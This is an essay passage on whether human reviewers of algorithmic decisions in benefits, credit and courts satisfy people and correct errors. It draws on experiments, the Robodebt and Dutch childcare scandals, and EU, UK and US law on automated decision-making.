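Differences in the human's role probably explain much of the disagreement. In every system that Horvath and colleagues described, an official processed the application, even when the algorithm made "100%" of the decision, so nobody had to choose between a system with a human and one without. If a small human role is enough to satisfy people, all the British systems already had one, and a larger share would add little. The shares are also hard to picture, since an official who makes a quarter of a decision might check one document or have the last word. Wang and colleagues' job seekers had a clearer choice, between an AI alone and a human advised by one, and they strongly preferred the human.

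People also seem more satisfied when a human makes the final decision than when a human only supervises. The hybrid judge makes the decision and uses the algorithm as advice, whereas the bank employee checks a decision the algorithm has already made. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people think of a decision-maker as either human or not, and may have put the bank's process in the non-human category because the algorithm decided first. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people rated a process where a human supervised every algorithmic decision as no fairer than full automation. However, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, describes a study in which oversight did raise fairness ratings, but not to the level of purely human decisions.

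The studies compared here differ in many other ways. None of the experiments tested the human's role directly by keeping the case the same and varying only whether the human decides with the algorithm's advice, checks its decision or hears appeals.

The stakes of the decision explain less. Yurrita and colleagues varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Participants saw the house loan as far more serious, but oversight had no detectable effect on their ratings of either. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people whether they would want each procedure for decisions about themselves and for decisions about the public, and the answers hardly differed. Familiarity may matter more than seriousness. In the loan study, 72 per cent of participants had heard of or dealt with algorithms that make loan decisions. An algorithm that sentences a robber is a much less familiar idea, so human involvement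 may do more to reassure people.

Wang and colleagues and Horvath and colleagues both studied choices and reached very different results, so the difference between choosing and rating does not explain the disagreement. The kind of rating might explain it. Yurrita and colleagues averaged the answers to seven questions on topics such as consistency, bias and the chance to correct mistakes. The 2021 review describes an experiment in Germany and the United States in which people rated algorithms higher for consistency and humans higher for personableness. When people see advantages on both sides, those advantages can cancel out in an average. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked a single question about how fair the procedure was, which let participants decide what mattered most.

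### What people want from an appeal

The results on appeals are much more consistent. The British respondents, the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study and the participants in the loan experiment all favoured processes that allowed appeals.

Yurrita and colleagues tested two kinds of appeal. In one, the refused applicant could object and send more information, and the same system would reassess the application. In the other, a human who had not been involved would make a new decision from the information the applicant had already sent. Fairness ratings did not detectably differ between the two, except that the human reviewer scored higher on a question about ethical standards. Either appeal raised ratings for voice, but they stayed negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, voice averaged −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when the applicant could send more information and −0.65 when a human made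 a new decision.

According to Yurrita and colleagues, Lyons and others had found a clearer preference in 2022. Their participants compared several kinds of appeal and thought the one that accepted new information was fairest because it gave the applicant a voice. Perhaps people notice the difference between appeals only when they see them side by side. When participants had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out.

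Other things being equal, people still tend to prefer a human reviewer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose that applicants do so because they want to improve their chances and expect a human to be easier to influence. In an online study, people who wanted more control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. This motive is instrumental, but it isn't quite a wish for accuracy, because an official who will listen to a widow's explanation may also give in to a persuasive applicant who doesn't qualify.

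The appeal that people like best may also be the wrong one for the case. If the widow sent BOSCO more information, the program would skip the same test again. She would do better with an official who knows the rules and properly reviews her existing application.

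## Do human reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

In most experiments, human reviewers catch few of the machine's mistakes and add some of their own, though a quick look by a judge may be enough to make a decision seem fair. Reviewers seem to do better when they know something relevant that the software doesn't, and when they form a view of the case before seeing its answer.

As with appeals, a reviewer helps only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. That is harder when she checks every case, because most of the decisions are already correct. Suppose a program decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. If she corrects 30 of those mistakes but also wrongly changes one in 30 of the 900 correct decisions, there are still 100 wrong decisions.

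### Where review breaks down

To correct a widow's wrongful refusal, an official checking BOSCO's decisions would have to notice that the program had skipped a test, which might take ten minutes. If her manager expects her to clear sixty files an hour, she will look at the income figure and move on. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which examines how staff use a risk score, cites research showing that people rely more on software when the task is complex and time is short.

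Even with enough time, she may not have the program's reasons. If the screen shows only "refused", she has to redo the whole assessment to find the fault. Reasons could save her that work, but explanations can mislead reviewers. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes several experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and in one case even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

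She may also defer to the program. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct about three times as often as they actually were. Detroit police arrested a man because of a match that was plainly wrong.

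Other reviewers accept the machine's advice only when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. In experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert that a teacher would perform badly, along with evidence that pointed the other way. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

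A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after a childcare benefits scandal had turned discrimination by officials and algorithms into a national issue, which may have made the civil servants more careful. So the evidence for selective adherence in these experiments comes from ordinary citizens, and the effect may be weaker among officials who know that people are watching for it.

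Finally, a reviewer who spots a mistake still has to overrule the machine, which can be risky because she can no longer blame the software if the result is wrong. Overruling it to release a defendant is riskier than overruling it to jail one, because the public is likely to hear about a murder committed by a defendant released despite a high risk score, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants and jailed them instead. Fear of blame would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the scores were too lenient.

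### Rules that assume review works

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions that software makes alone, and an agency can get around these restrictions by having an official sign each result. Others require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice. The most demanding call for "meaningful" review, in which the official understands the system, can overrule it and weighs all other relevant factors.

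Green argues that hardly any evidence supports rules requiring human oversight. People allowed to override an algorithm usually do so in the wrong cases. Neither training reviewers nor telling them to check the output eliminates automation bias. Requiring oversight can make things worse by inviting human-washing and shifting blame for the software's mistakes from agency heads to frontline staff who had no part in choosing it.

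One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult its scores when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. A score is no use to a judge if it can only confirm what she has already decided, but if it can change her mind, the court's worries about errors and bias apply.

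Green's case is strongest for predictions, which are the subject of most of the research. A reviewer has to guess whether a defendant will reoffend, but can establish whether an applicant is a widow from a marriage certificate and a death certificate. The poor record of people who second-guess predictions is therefore weak evidence of how well officials check facts.

### A small experiment on adjusting predictions

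Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether a reviewer improves on a prediction. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American teenagers had ranked, on a scale of 100, in a national maths test. They had nine facts about each teenager, such as favourite subject and family background. For each block of five teenagers, participants chose to receive estimates from an algorithm or from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 places on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it. Participants earned more for more accurate predictions.

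The people who had to accept the estimates chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and the option to make changes raised this by 7 percentage points. But it also made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 places instead of 17.4. Reviewers changed 63 per cent of the estimates, but they were less likely to change those with the largest errors (60 per cent) than the rest (64 per cent). When they did adjust a badly wrong estimate, they moved it less. They also made smaller changes to the algorithm's estimates than to the human ones, although the two were almost identical.

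The worst errors were so hard to see because the participants had the same nine facts as the algorithm. Where it was badly wrong, those facts were probably misleading, as with a teenager from a wealthy family who planned to take a doctorate but did terribly in the test, and they would mislead a reviewer too.

An increase of 0.6 in an error of 17.4 is also small, and nobody in the experiment was an expert or learned how accurate their earlier predictions had been, so I wouldn't conclude that reviewers make decisions much worse. Their failure as an emergency brake, the job most people have in mind for them, is more telling. The participants still wanted a human to do that job. Asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they gave an average answer of 75.

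### Judges with a risk score

Judges are experts, and they often know things about a defendant that the software does not. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research, mostly from the United States, on how judges use risk scores for bail, sentencing and parole. They concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects". One meta-analysis of 22 studies found small falls in jailing and reoffending after courts introduced scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

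The best evidence comes from the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. In a randomly chosen subset, judges deciding on release before trial received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts about the defendant. They followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Yet they wrongly released or wrongly restricted people at rates that did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without the score. This held for men and women and across racial groups.

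The trial could have missed a small effect. The main outcomes occurred in about 30 per cent of cases, so if half the cases were in each group, the trial could reliably detect a change of about six percentage points but not one of two or three. The 70 per cent figure also doesn't show that judges deferred to the score, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it.

This trial tested whether the software improved the judges' decisions. An agency deciding whether to keep human reviewers needs to know whether people improve the software's decisions, which is what the Zurich experiment tested. In this court, human judges were a useful check on a tool that was too harsh. A later analysis of the trial found that if they had simply followed the score, they would have made more mistakes, mainly by setting cash bail for people who did not need it.

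Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in the court studies that judges rely too much on scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence on judges shrank over the years. This seems to contradict Green, but their main disagreement is over what happens when judges depart from the advice. Green thinks judges usually make bad departures, and evidence from Virginia supports this view in one respect, because judges who departed from the tool's advice gave Black defendants longer sentences. Later research is more mixed, and some judges do better than the algorithm.

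### A warning about a promising result

If reviewers bring their own prejudices, it might help to show them where the software is biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, who decided whether to grant prisoners parole in cases adapted from real ones. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and which facts contributed to the bias. Half of the prisoners had gone on to reoffend. The recommendations and charts were invented, and the recommendations were right half the time.

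The researchers report that the chart made decisions significantly fairer. They measured the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and white prisoners, ignoring its direction, and averaged it across participants. But they gave people more cases in each condition, and this average gap shrinks with more cases even if nobody is biased. The last row of the table shows the average gap that chance alone would produce if every participant were right 60 per cent of the time about both groups.

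| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

The gaps are no larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers of cases would not matter, but the arithmetic suggests that this imbalance accounts for the whole improvement. The chart may still work, and a repeat with equal numbers of cases would test this. Participants agreed with the AI's worthless advice 58.9 per cent of the time without the chart and 56.6 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. They also found the version with the chart harder to use.

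### Robodebt: no reviewer

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to find people who had been overpaid welfare and demand repayment, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Claimants had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported.

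The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The program would average her 13,000 dollars over the year's 26 fortnights and treat her as having hidden 500 dollars in every fortnight she was unemployed.

About 526,000 people received debt notices under the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules on calculating income (summarised in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report*, 2024). According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm.

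To review a case properly, an official would have had to get the person's payslips or bank statements for the fortnights in question before the notice went out. She would also have needed the power to drop the case if they matched what the person had reported. People can check facts like these well, but slowly. By the end of 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. If each check took an hour, the department would have needed more than 500 officials doing nothing else, and the government hoped to save those hours.

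Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging. These human reviewers found the mistake when people appealed, but they corrected individual debts, not the formula. Nobody with power over the formula acted on the tribunal's findings, so the scheme continued for everyone who had not appealed. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government only stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, and it reduced the debts to zero in 2020.

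### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a reviewer without reasons

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that the staff were not told why an application had scored highly. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which enforces privacy law, found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

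An official therefore opened a file knowing that the system had flagged it as suspicious, but not that the parent's nationality might be part of the reason, so she could not discount that factor. She may also have searched harder for mistakes because of the score. Anyone who searches enough childcare paperwork will find some, and they would then seem to confirm the score.

People made most of the decisions that followed. If parents did not prove that they had paid their share of the costs, the authority often reclaimed the entire year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next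 month.

For human review to work here, staff would have needed to see the reasons for each score, so that they could notice nationality among them and object. Mixing in some randomly chosen applications, without telling staff which were which, would also have helped to test whether the high scorers really had more mistakes. Above all, officials would have needed permission to treat small mistakes as minor. Without it, even a reviewer who had all the information could only have confirmed that a form was incomplete and sent the same ruinous bill.

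Adding a human reviewer would have prevented many of Robodebt's false debts. The Dutch case already had one, but she lacked both the information and the authority to protect the family.

### When review does help

The most important condition for correcting the machine's mistakes is probably having information that it lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of American bail judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, in which a minority of judges did better by overriding the algorithm than they would have by following it. These judges were much less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or whose case had aggravating details that the algorithm did not use. The unsuccessful judges tended to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but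 only the successful judges used the relevant parts. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only 62 judges.

Staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also seem to have used the caller's account and the family's records to judge the machine's risk scores. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Green acknowledges this case as an exception.

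In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with help from what they believed was an AI, which was sometimes wrong. The wrong advice harmed participants' judgements more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. An agency could therefore hide the software's answer until the official has recorded her own. This would save no labour, but the software could still catch her mistakes.

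Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ordinary people predicted reoffending quite well in an experiment that told them after each case whether they were right, and considerably worse in experiments that didn't. The researchers regard that feedback as unrealistic, since a judge may wait years to learn whether a defendant reoffends. A benefits office could give feedback sooner by having a second official recheck a random sample of files each month and show the first official what she missed.

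According to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, having to answer to others can reduce automation bias. This may partly explain why elected judges don't simply follow risk scores. Accountability only helps if people have to answer for wrongly following the machine as well as for wrongly overriding it, because officials who must justify only their overrides will learn to agree with the machine.

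Before an agency used an algorithm for important decisions, Green would require it to publish its reasons, along with evidence that the proposed reviewers improve the results, and get approval through a public process. The agency would have to fix or abandon a faulty algorithm rather than rely on staff to catch the faults. The weak point is the comparison, because an agency that failed the test might keep relying on officials who decide badly without the software. A fair test would measure officials alone, software alone and the two together on the same cases.

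Testing in advance also won't find every fault, so the agency has to learn from its reviewers afterwards. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission wanted people to know when a machine had decided their case and how to challenge the result, and it proposed a body to monitor such systems. Such a body could have treated the tribunal's early rulings against income averaging as evidence that the formula was faulty, and most of the half a million notices might never have gone out.

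## Which of these demands are legal rights, and are those rights growing or shrinking?

People in the European Union already have the legal right to learn that a machine decided their case and to challenge the result, as the Robodebt commission wanted for Australians. They can also demand reasons and ask for a human to review the decision. But most of these rights apply only when software decided alone, so an agency can avoid them by involving an official. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out how much that official must do. Americans have few rights that deal specifically with software and rely mostly on older rules about fair hearings. Since 2025, European lawmakers have relaxed or postponed several of the rules, while senior judges have insisted that humans keep deciding court cases.

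### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them as seriously. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, express a view and contest the decision.

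A benefits program like BOSCO would normally need a law to authorise it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has held that such a law must give people at least the same three rights. A widow whom BOSCO refused could therefore ask an official to hear her and reconsider, but Article 22 does not entitle her to put her case before the refusal.

The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a credit score was itself an automated decision, because a low one led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency that produced the score. A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weighting secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. If the court had accepted that argument, nobody would have had to explain the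 refusal to OQ, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so organisations must obey it even if nobody complains. This helps people who never learn that a program decided their case.

A separate EU directive covers the police and criminal courts. It bans fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal position unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. A European court could therefore let software decide bail only if a law allowed it.

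### The right to reasons

In 2025 the CJEU found a right to an explanation in Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the right existed, because Article 22 does not mention explanations and the preamble, which does, cannot create a right by itself.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says she could demand a description of the procedure clear enough for her to understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing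 over the algorithm is not enough. The company might instead explain the procedure by telling her how much different data would have changed the result, much as the counterfactual letter did in the German daycare experiment.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exclude the right in every case involving a trade secret.

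According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the judgment requires the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". An empty explanation would fail this test, and a list of factors from LIME might too, because LIME describes a simple imitation of the system. The court has in effect asked for faithful explanations, which are hard to produce for the most complex software.

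These rights don't apply if an official properly decides the case with the software's advice, because the decision is then not solely automated. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of these cases. Article 86 lets people ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. It applies to AI that the Act classes as high-risk, including systems for benefits, credit, visas and courts.

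The Act would probably not help the widow. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by humans, and that describes BOSCO. She would have to rely on the GDPR. If an official had signed her refusal, she would first have to show that the official had no real part in the decision.

### When does a human count?

Under guidance that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's result without any real influence on it does not count as human involvement.

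California has adopted a similar definition for private companies. A human reviewer there must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The test in UK law is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person (*Article 22A*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

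A rubber stamp does not count as a human decision because people would otherwise lose their rights and get nothing in return. If an official could turn BOSCO's refusals into human decisions by signing a list of them, the widow could no longer demand an explanation or a fresh look under the GDPR, even though nobody had read her file.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who led civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, thinks this is already easy to do. Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, cites a French administrative judge, Marc Clément, who expects officials to sign off long schedules of decisions prepared by a machine. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, adds that a judge with 1,000 recommended decisions to check would inevitably approve them. Checking them for ten minutes each would take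 about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

Courts sometimes check whether a human review was meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard cases brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but it did not show what those employees knew or were qualified to judge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court found that the human review was little more than symbolic. It mattered greatly that the court asked Uber for proof, because drivers cannot find out what happened inside the company.

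How often the human agrees with the machine is a poorer test. If a program is right in 97 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent of its results, only slightly fewer than a reviewer who approves everything. The CJEU's test in SCHUFA, whether a low score almost always led to refusal, better shows who actually decides. Under that test, the American bail judges who followed a risk score 70 per cent of the time would probably count as making their own decisions.

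All these tests concern whether the reviewer had a proper chance to intervene. Even conscientious reviewers tend to defer to machines, so an agency could pass every test and still correct few mistakes. Article 14 of the AI Act goes a little further by requiring makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override or stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. But the duty falls on the makers, and a claimant cannot use it to demand a better reviewer for her own case.

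### Is there a right to a human judge?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, guarantees a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It does not specify that the judges must be human, and the European Court of Human Rights has never ruled on a machine judge. In a 2020 case about Icelandic judges, the court held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen for their competence and moral integrity. That description fits people much better than programs, but the court was not considering whether a program could be a judge.

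Vos doubted in 2024 that Article 6 would settle whether people have a right to a human judge, because somebody may one day prove that an AI is fair and impartial. By 2026 he thought that an AI could probably never be an independent and impartial tribunal, though he acknowledged that others disagree. In any case, he considers the right to a human judge so well established in English law that only legislation could remove it.

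Article 6 offers less protection against automation in a benefits office than in a court. Under long-standing case law, an agency that is not an independent tribunal may make the first decision as long as the person can then take the case to a court with full power to re-examine it. So a country could probably let software refuse benefits if human judges hear the appeals and can correct errors of both fact and law. Vos makes the same distinction in a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026). He accepts that a government may use AI to decide the amount of a pension, but calls a final judicial decision a person's last chance to challenge it.

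The AI Act also says that the final decision in court cases must remain "a human-driven activity", but only in its non-binding preamble. The binding articles class AI that helps courts find facts or apply the law as high-risk, so judges may use it under the Act's safeguards. France has a firmer rule, dating from 1978, which forbids court decisions that assess a person's behaviour from resting on an automated profile.

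### Hearings in the United States

The US Constitution forbids governments from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, with an impartial decision-maker who gives reasons and identifies the evidence. This comes closer than Article 22 to what the Spanish widow would have wanted, because it lets people speak before they lose anything. But the ruling protects people who already receive a benefit, and her claim was a new application.

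Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. Judges now weigh what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost. Under this test, safeguards matter largely because they reduce mistakes. If software became more accurate than officials, an agency could argue that human review no longer adds enough to justify its cost.

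*State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin case about sentencing with COMPAS scores, shows that due process may require little explanation. Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula the company kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it was enough that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score. But it required written warnings to judges, including one that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, and it barred judges from treating the score as decisive. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

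Houston's school district rated teachers with a secret formula that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss those with low scores. Teachers could not check the calculation, and the district admitted that it could not quickly correct one teacher's score because any correction could change everybody else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

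The Houston judge left the formula secret. He objected to dismissing people based on a number they could not test, so an employer could respond by disclosing more or by dropping the number. The courts also differed on how much the score had mattered. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job because of her score.

Some states have gone further by passing laws. Since 2025, Virginia has required that humans make bail, sentencing, parole and other criminal justice decisions, and defendants may challenge an AI tool's recommendation. When California's rules for companies take full effect in January 2027, people will be able to opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, unless the company offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Neither state's law would have helped Catherine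 Taylor, the Arkansas woman whom a background check wrongly flagged.

### Which way the law is moving

The clearest loss of rights is in the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now generally automate serious decisions without one of the three exceptions, as long as they tell the person, let her respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. Ministers can also regulate what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could make that standard easier to meet.

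This matters most to people dealing with companies, such as job applicants. British benefits claimants lose less, because the law already let public agencies automate decisions as long as people had a right to ask for reconsideration.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to the EU's own Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the privacy campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that a company could then justify automation by building its business around it. The proposal would have affected benefits offices less, because they rely on laws rather than contracts, and it would have kept the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

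Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council draft appeared to have dropped them. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised draft in May restated people's right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated processing. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start once the European Parliament has settled its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

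The EU has, however, postponed much of the AI Act. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the regulation that postponed it was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems such as those used in benefits and courts. Until then, makers do not have to meet the Act's standards for human oversight, and agencies do not have to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case.

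It is less clear whether Article 86, the right to an explanation, applies yet. It is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, so it should have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the postponed chapter. An agency that did not want to explain itself could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

In 2025 Colorado's legislature also delayed the start of the state's 2024 AI law, from February to June 2026. The law was written to give people reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human.

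Courts are moving the other way, at least in their written rules. In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the judge in charge of AI policy in England and Wales, issued a position statement that bars AI from determining the outcome of a case. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that judges must also review, verify and approve every AI output they use. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, an Indian state, barred judges in its lower courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (2026), by the blogger rawveg, reports that India as a whole will not let AI judge cases either, despite a backlog of more than 56 million in June 2026.

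International bodies have taken the same side but cannot enforce their views. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, published guidelines on AI in courts in December 2025 that include human oversight as a principle. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued earlier that year that people should have access to a human judge. A litigant cannot sue based on either document, but she could cite them to a court deciding what Article 6 requires.

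### Machines for mechanical decisions

Vos would allow some exceptions. In his 2024 lecture he placed decisions on a spectrum. "Broadly mechanical decisions" are at one end, such as setting a pension or benefit, or compensation for an injury and lost earnings. He thinks people may come to accept machines for these, especially if they can appeal to a human judge. Decisions that depend on empathy are at the other end, such as whether to take a child from its parents or switch off life support. He puts more complex legal advice and judgments in between, where a machine may soon produce in minutes an answer that a human would need days to check.

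German law already has a version of this idea. Since 2017 it has let agencies issue fully automated decisions if a law permits it and the official would have had no discretion. This line is easier to apply than Vos's because a court can tell from a statute whether it leaves officials a choice.

However, a machine can misapply even a mechanical rule. BOSCO's rules left little to judgment, but the program still skipped a test, and Robodebt went wrong using simple division. Injury compensation is also less mechanical than it sounds. Multiplying lost wages by years is arithmetic, but someone must first decide how long the claimant would have kept working and how much pain she is in. Vos's proposal therefore needs its appeal to a human.

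By 2026 Vos had also said that a machine should make a judicial decision only if the parties give fully informed consent and Parliament has first changed the law. He left open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge. Consent works well between two companies that want a quick valuation of some shares. It protects people less when the human alternative is slow, as Vos expects it to be. A builder who needs a 3,000-pound payment to cover this month's wages may choose a machine's ruling today over a judge's next year, even if he would prefer a judge.

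Other senior judges are now considering similar exceptions. In November 2026 Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, said courts might come to accept automated rulings in low-value civil disputes, especially if the parties agree, according to *AI искове, AI съдия* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. He cited a "tsunami" of claims that people are preparing with AI. He also warned that as the software becomes more reliable, human reviewers become more likely to approve its rulings without scrutiny.

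### What the changes reveal about lawmakers

Most of these reasons concern cost and workload. The Commission presented its proposals as simplification, and Lord Sales wants to keep the courts from being overwhelmed. None of the changes followed evidence that people had stopped wanting explanations or human review. Lawmakers relax a safeguard when they think its benefits are not worth the expense or delay, or when organisations that dislike it have lobbied well.

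New safeguards are an equally weak guide to public opinion. France restricted the use of automated profiles in court in 1978, when few people could have had experience of them. Judges who insist on human judges may be defending an important principle, but they are also defending their own profession. Vos warns that lawyers and judges would lose public confidence if they appeared self-serving.

The number of people who use their rights would be better evidence of demand. If requests for human review fell year after year, people might be growing comfortable with automated decisions. They might also have stopped expecting a review to help, or never learned that they could ask for one.

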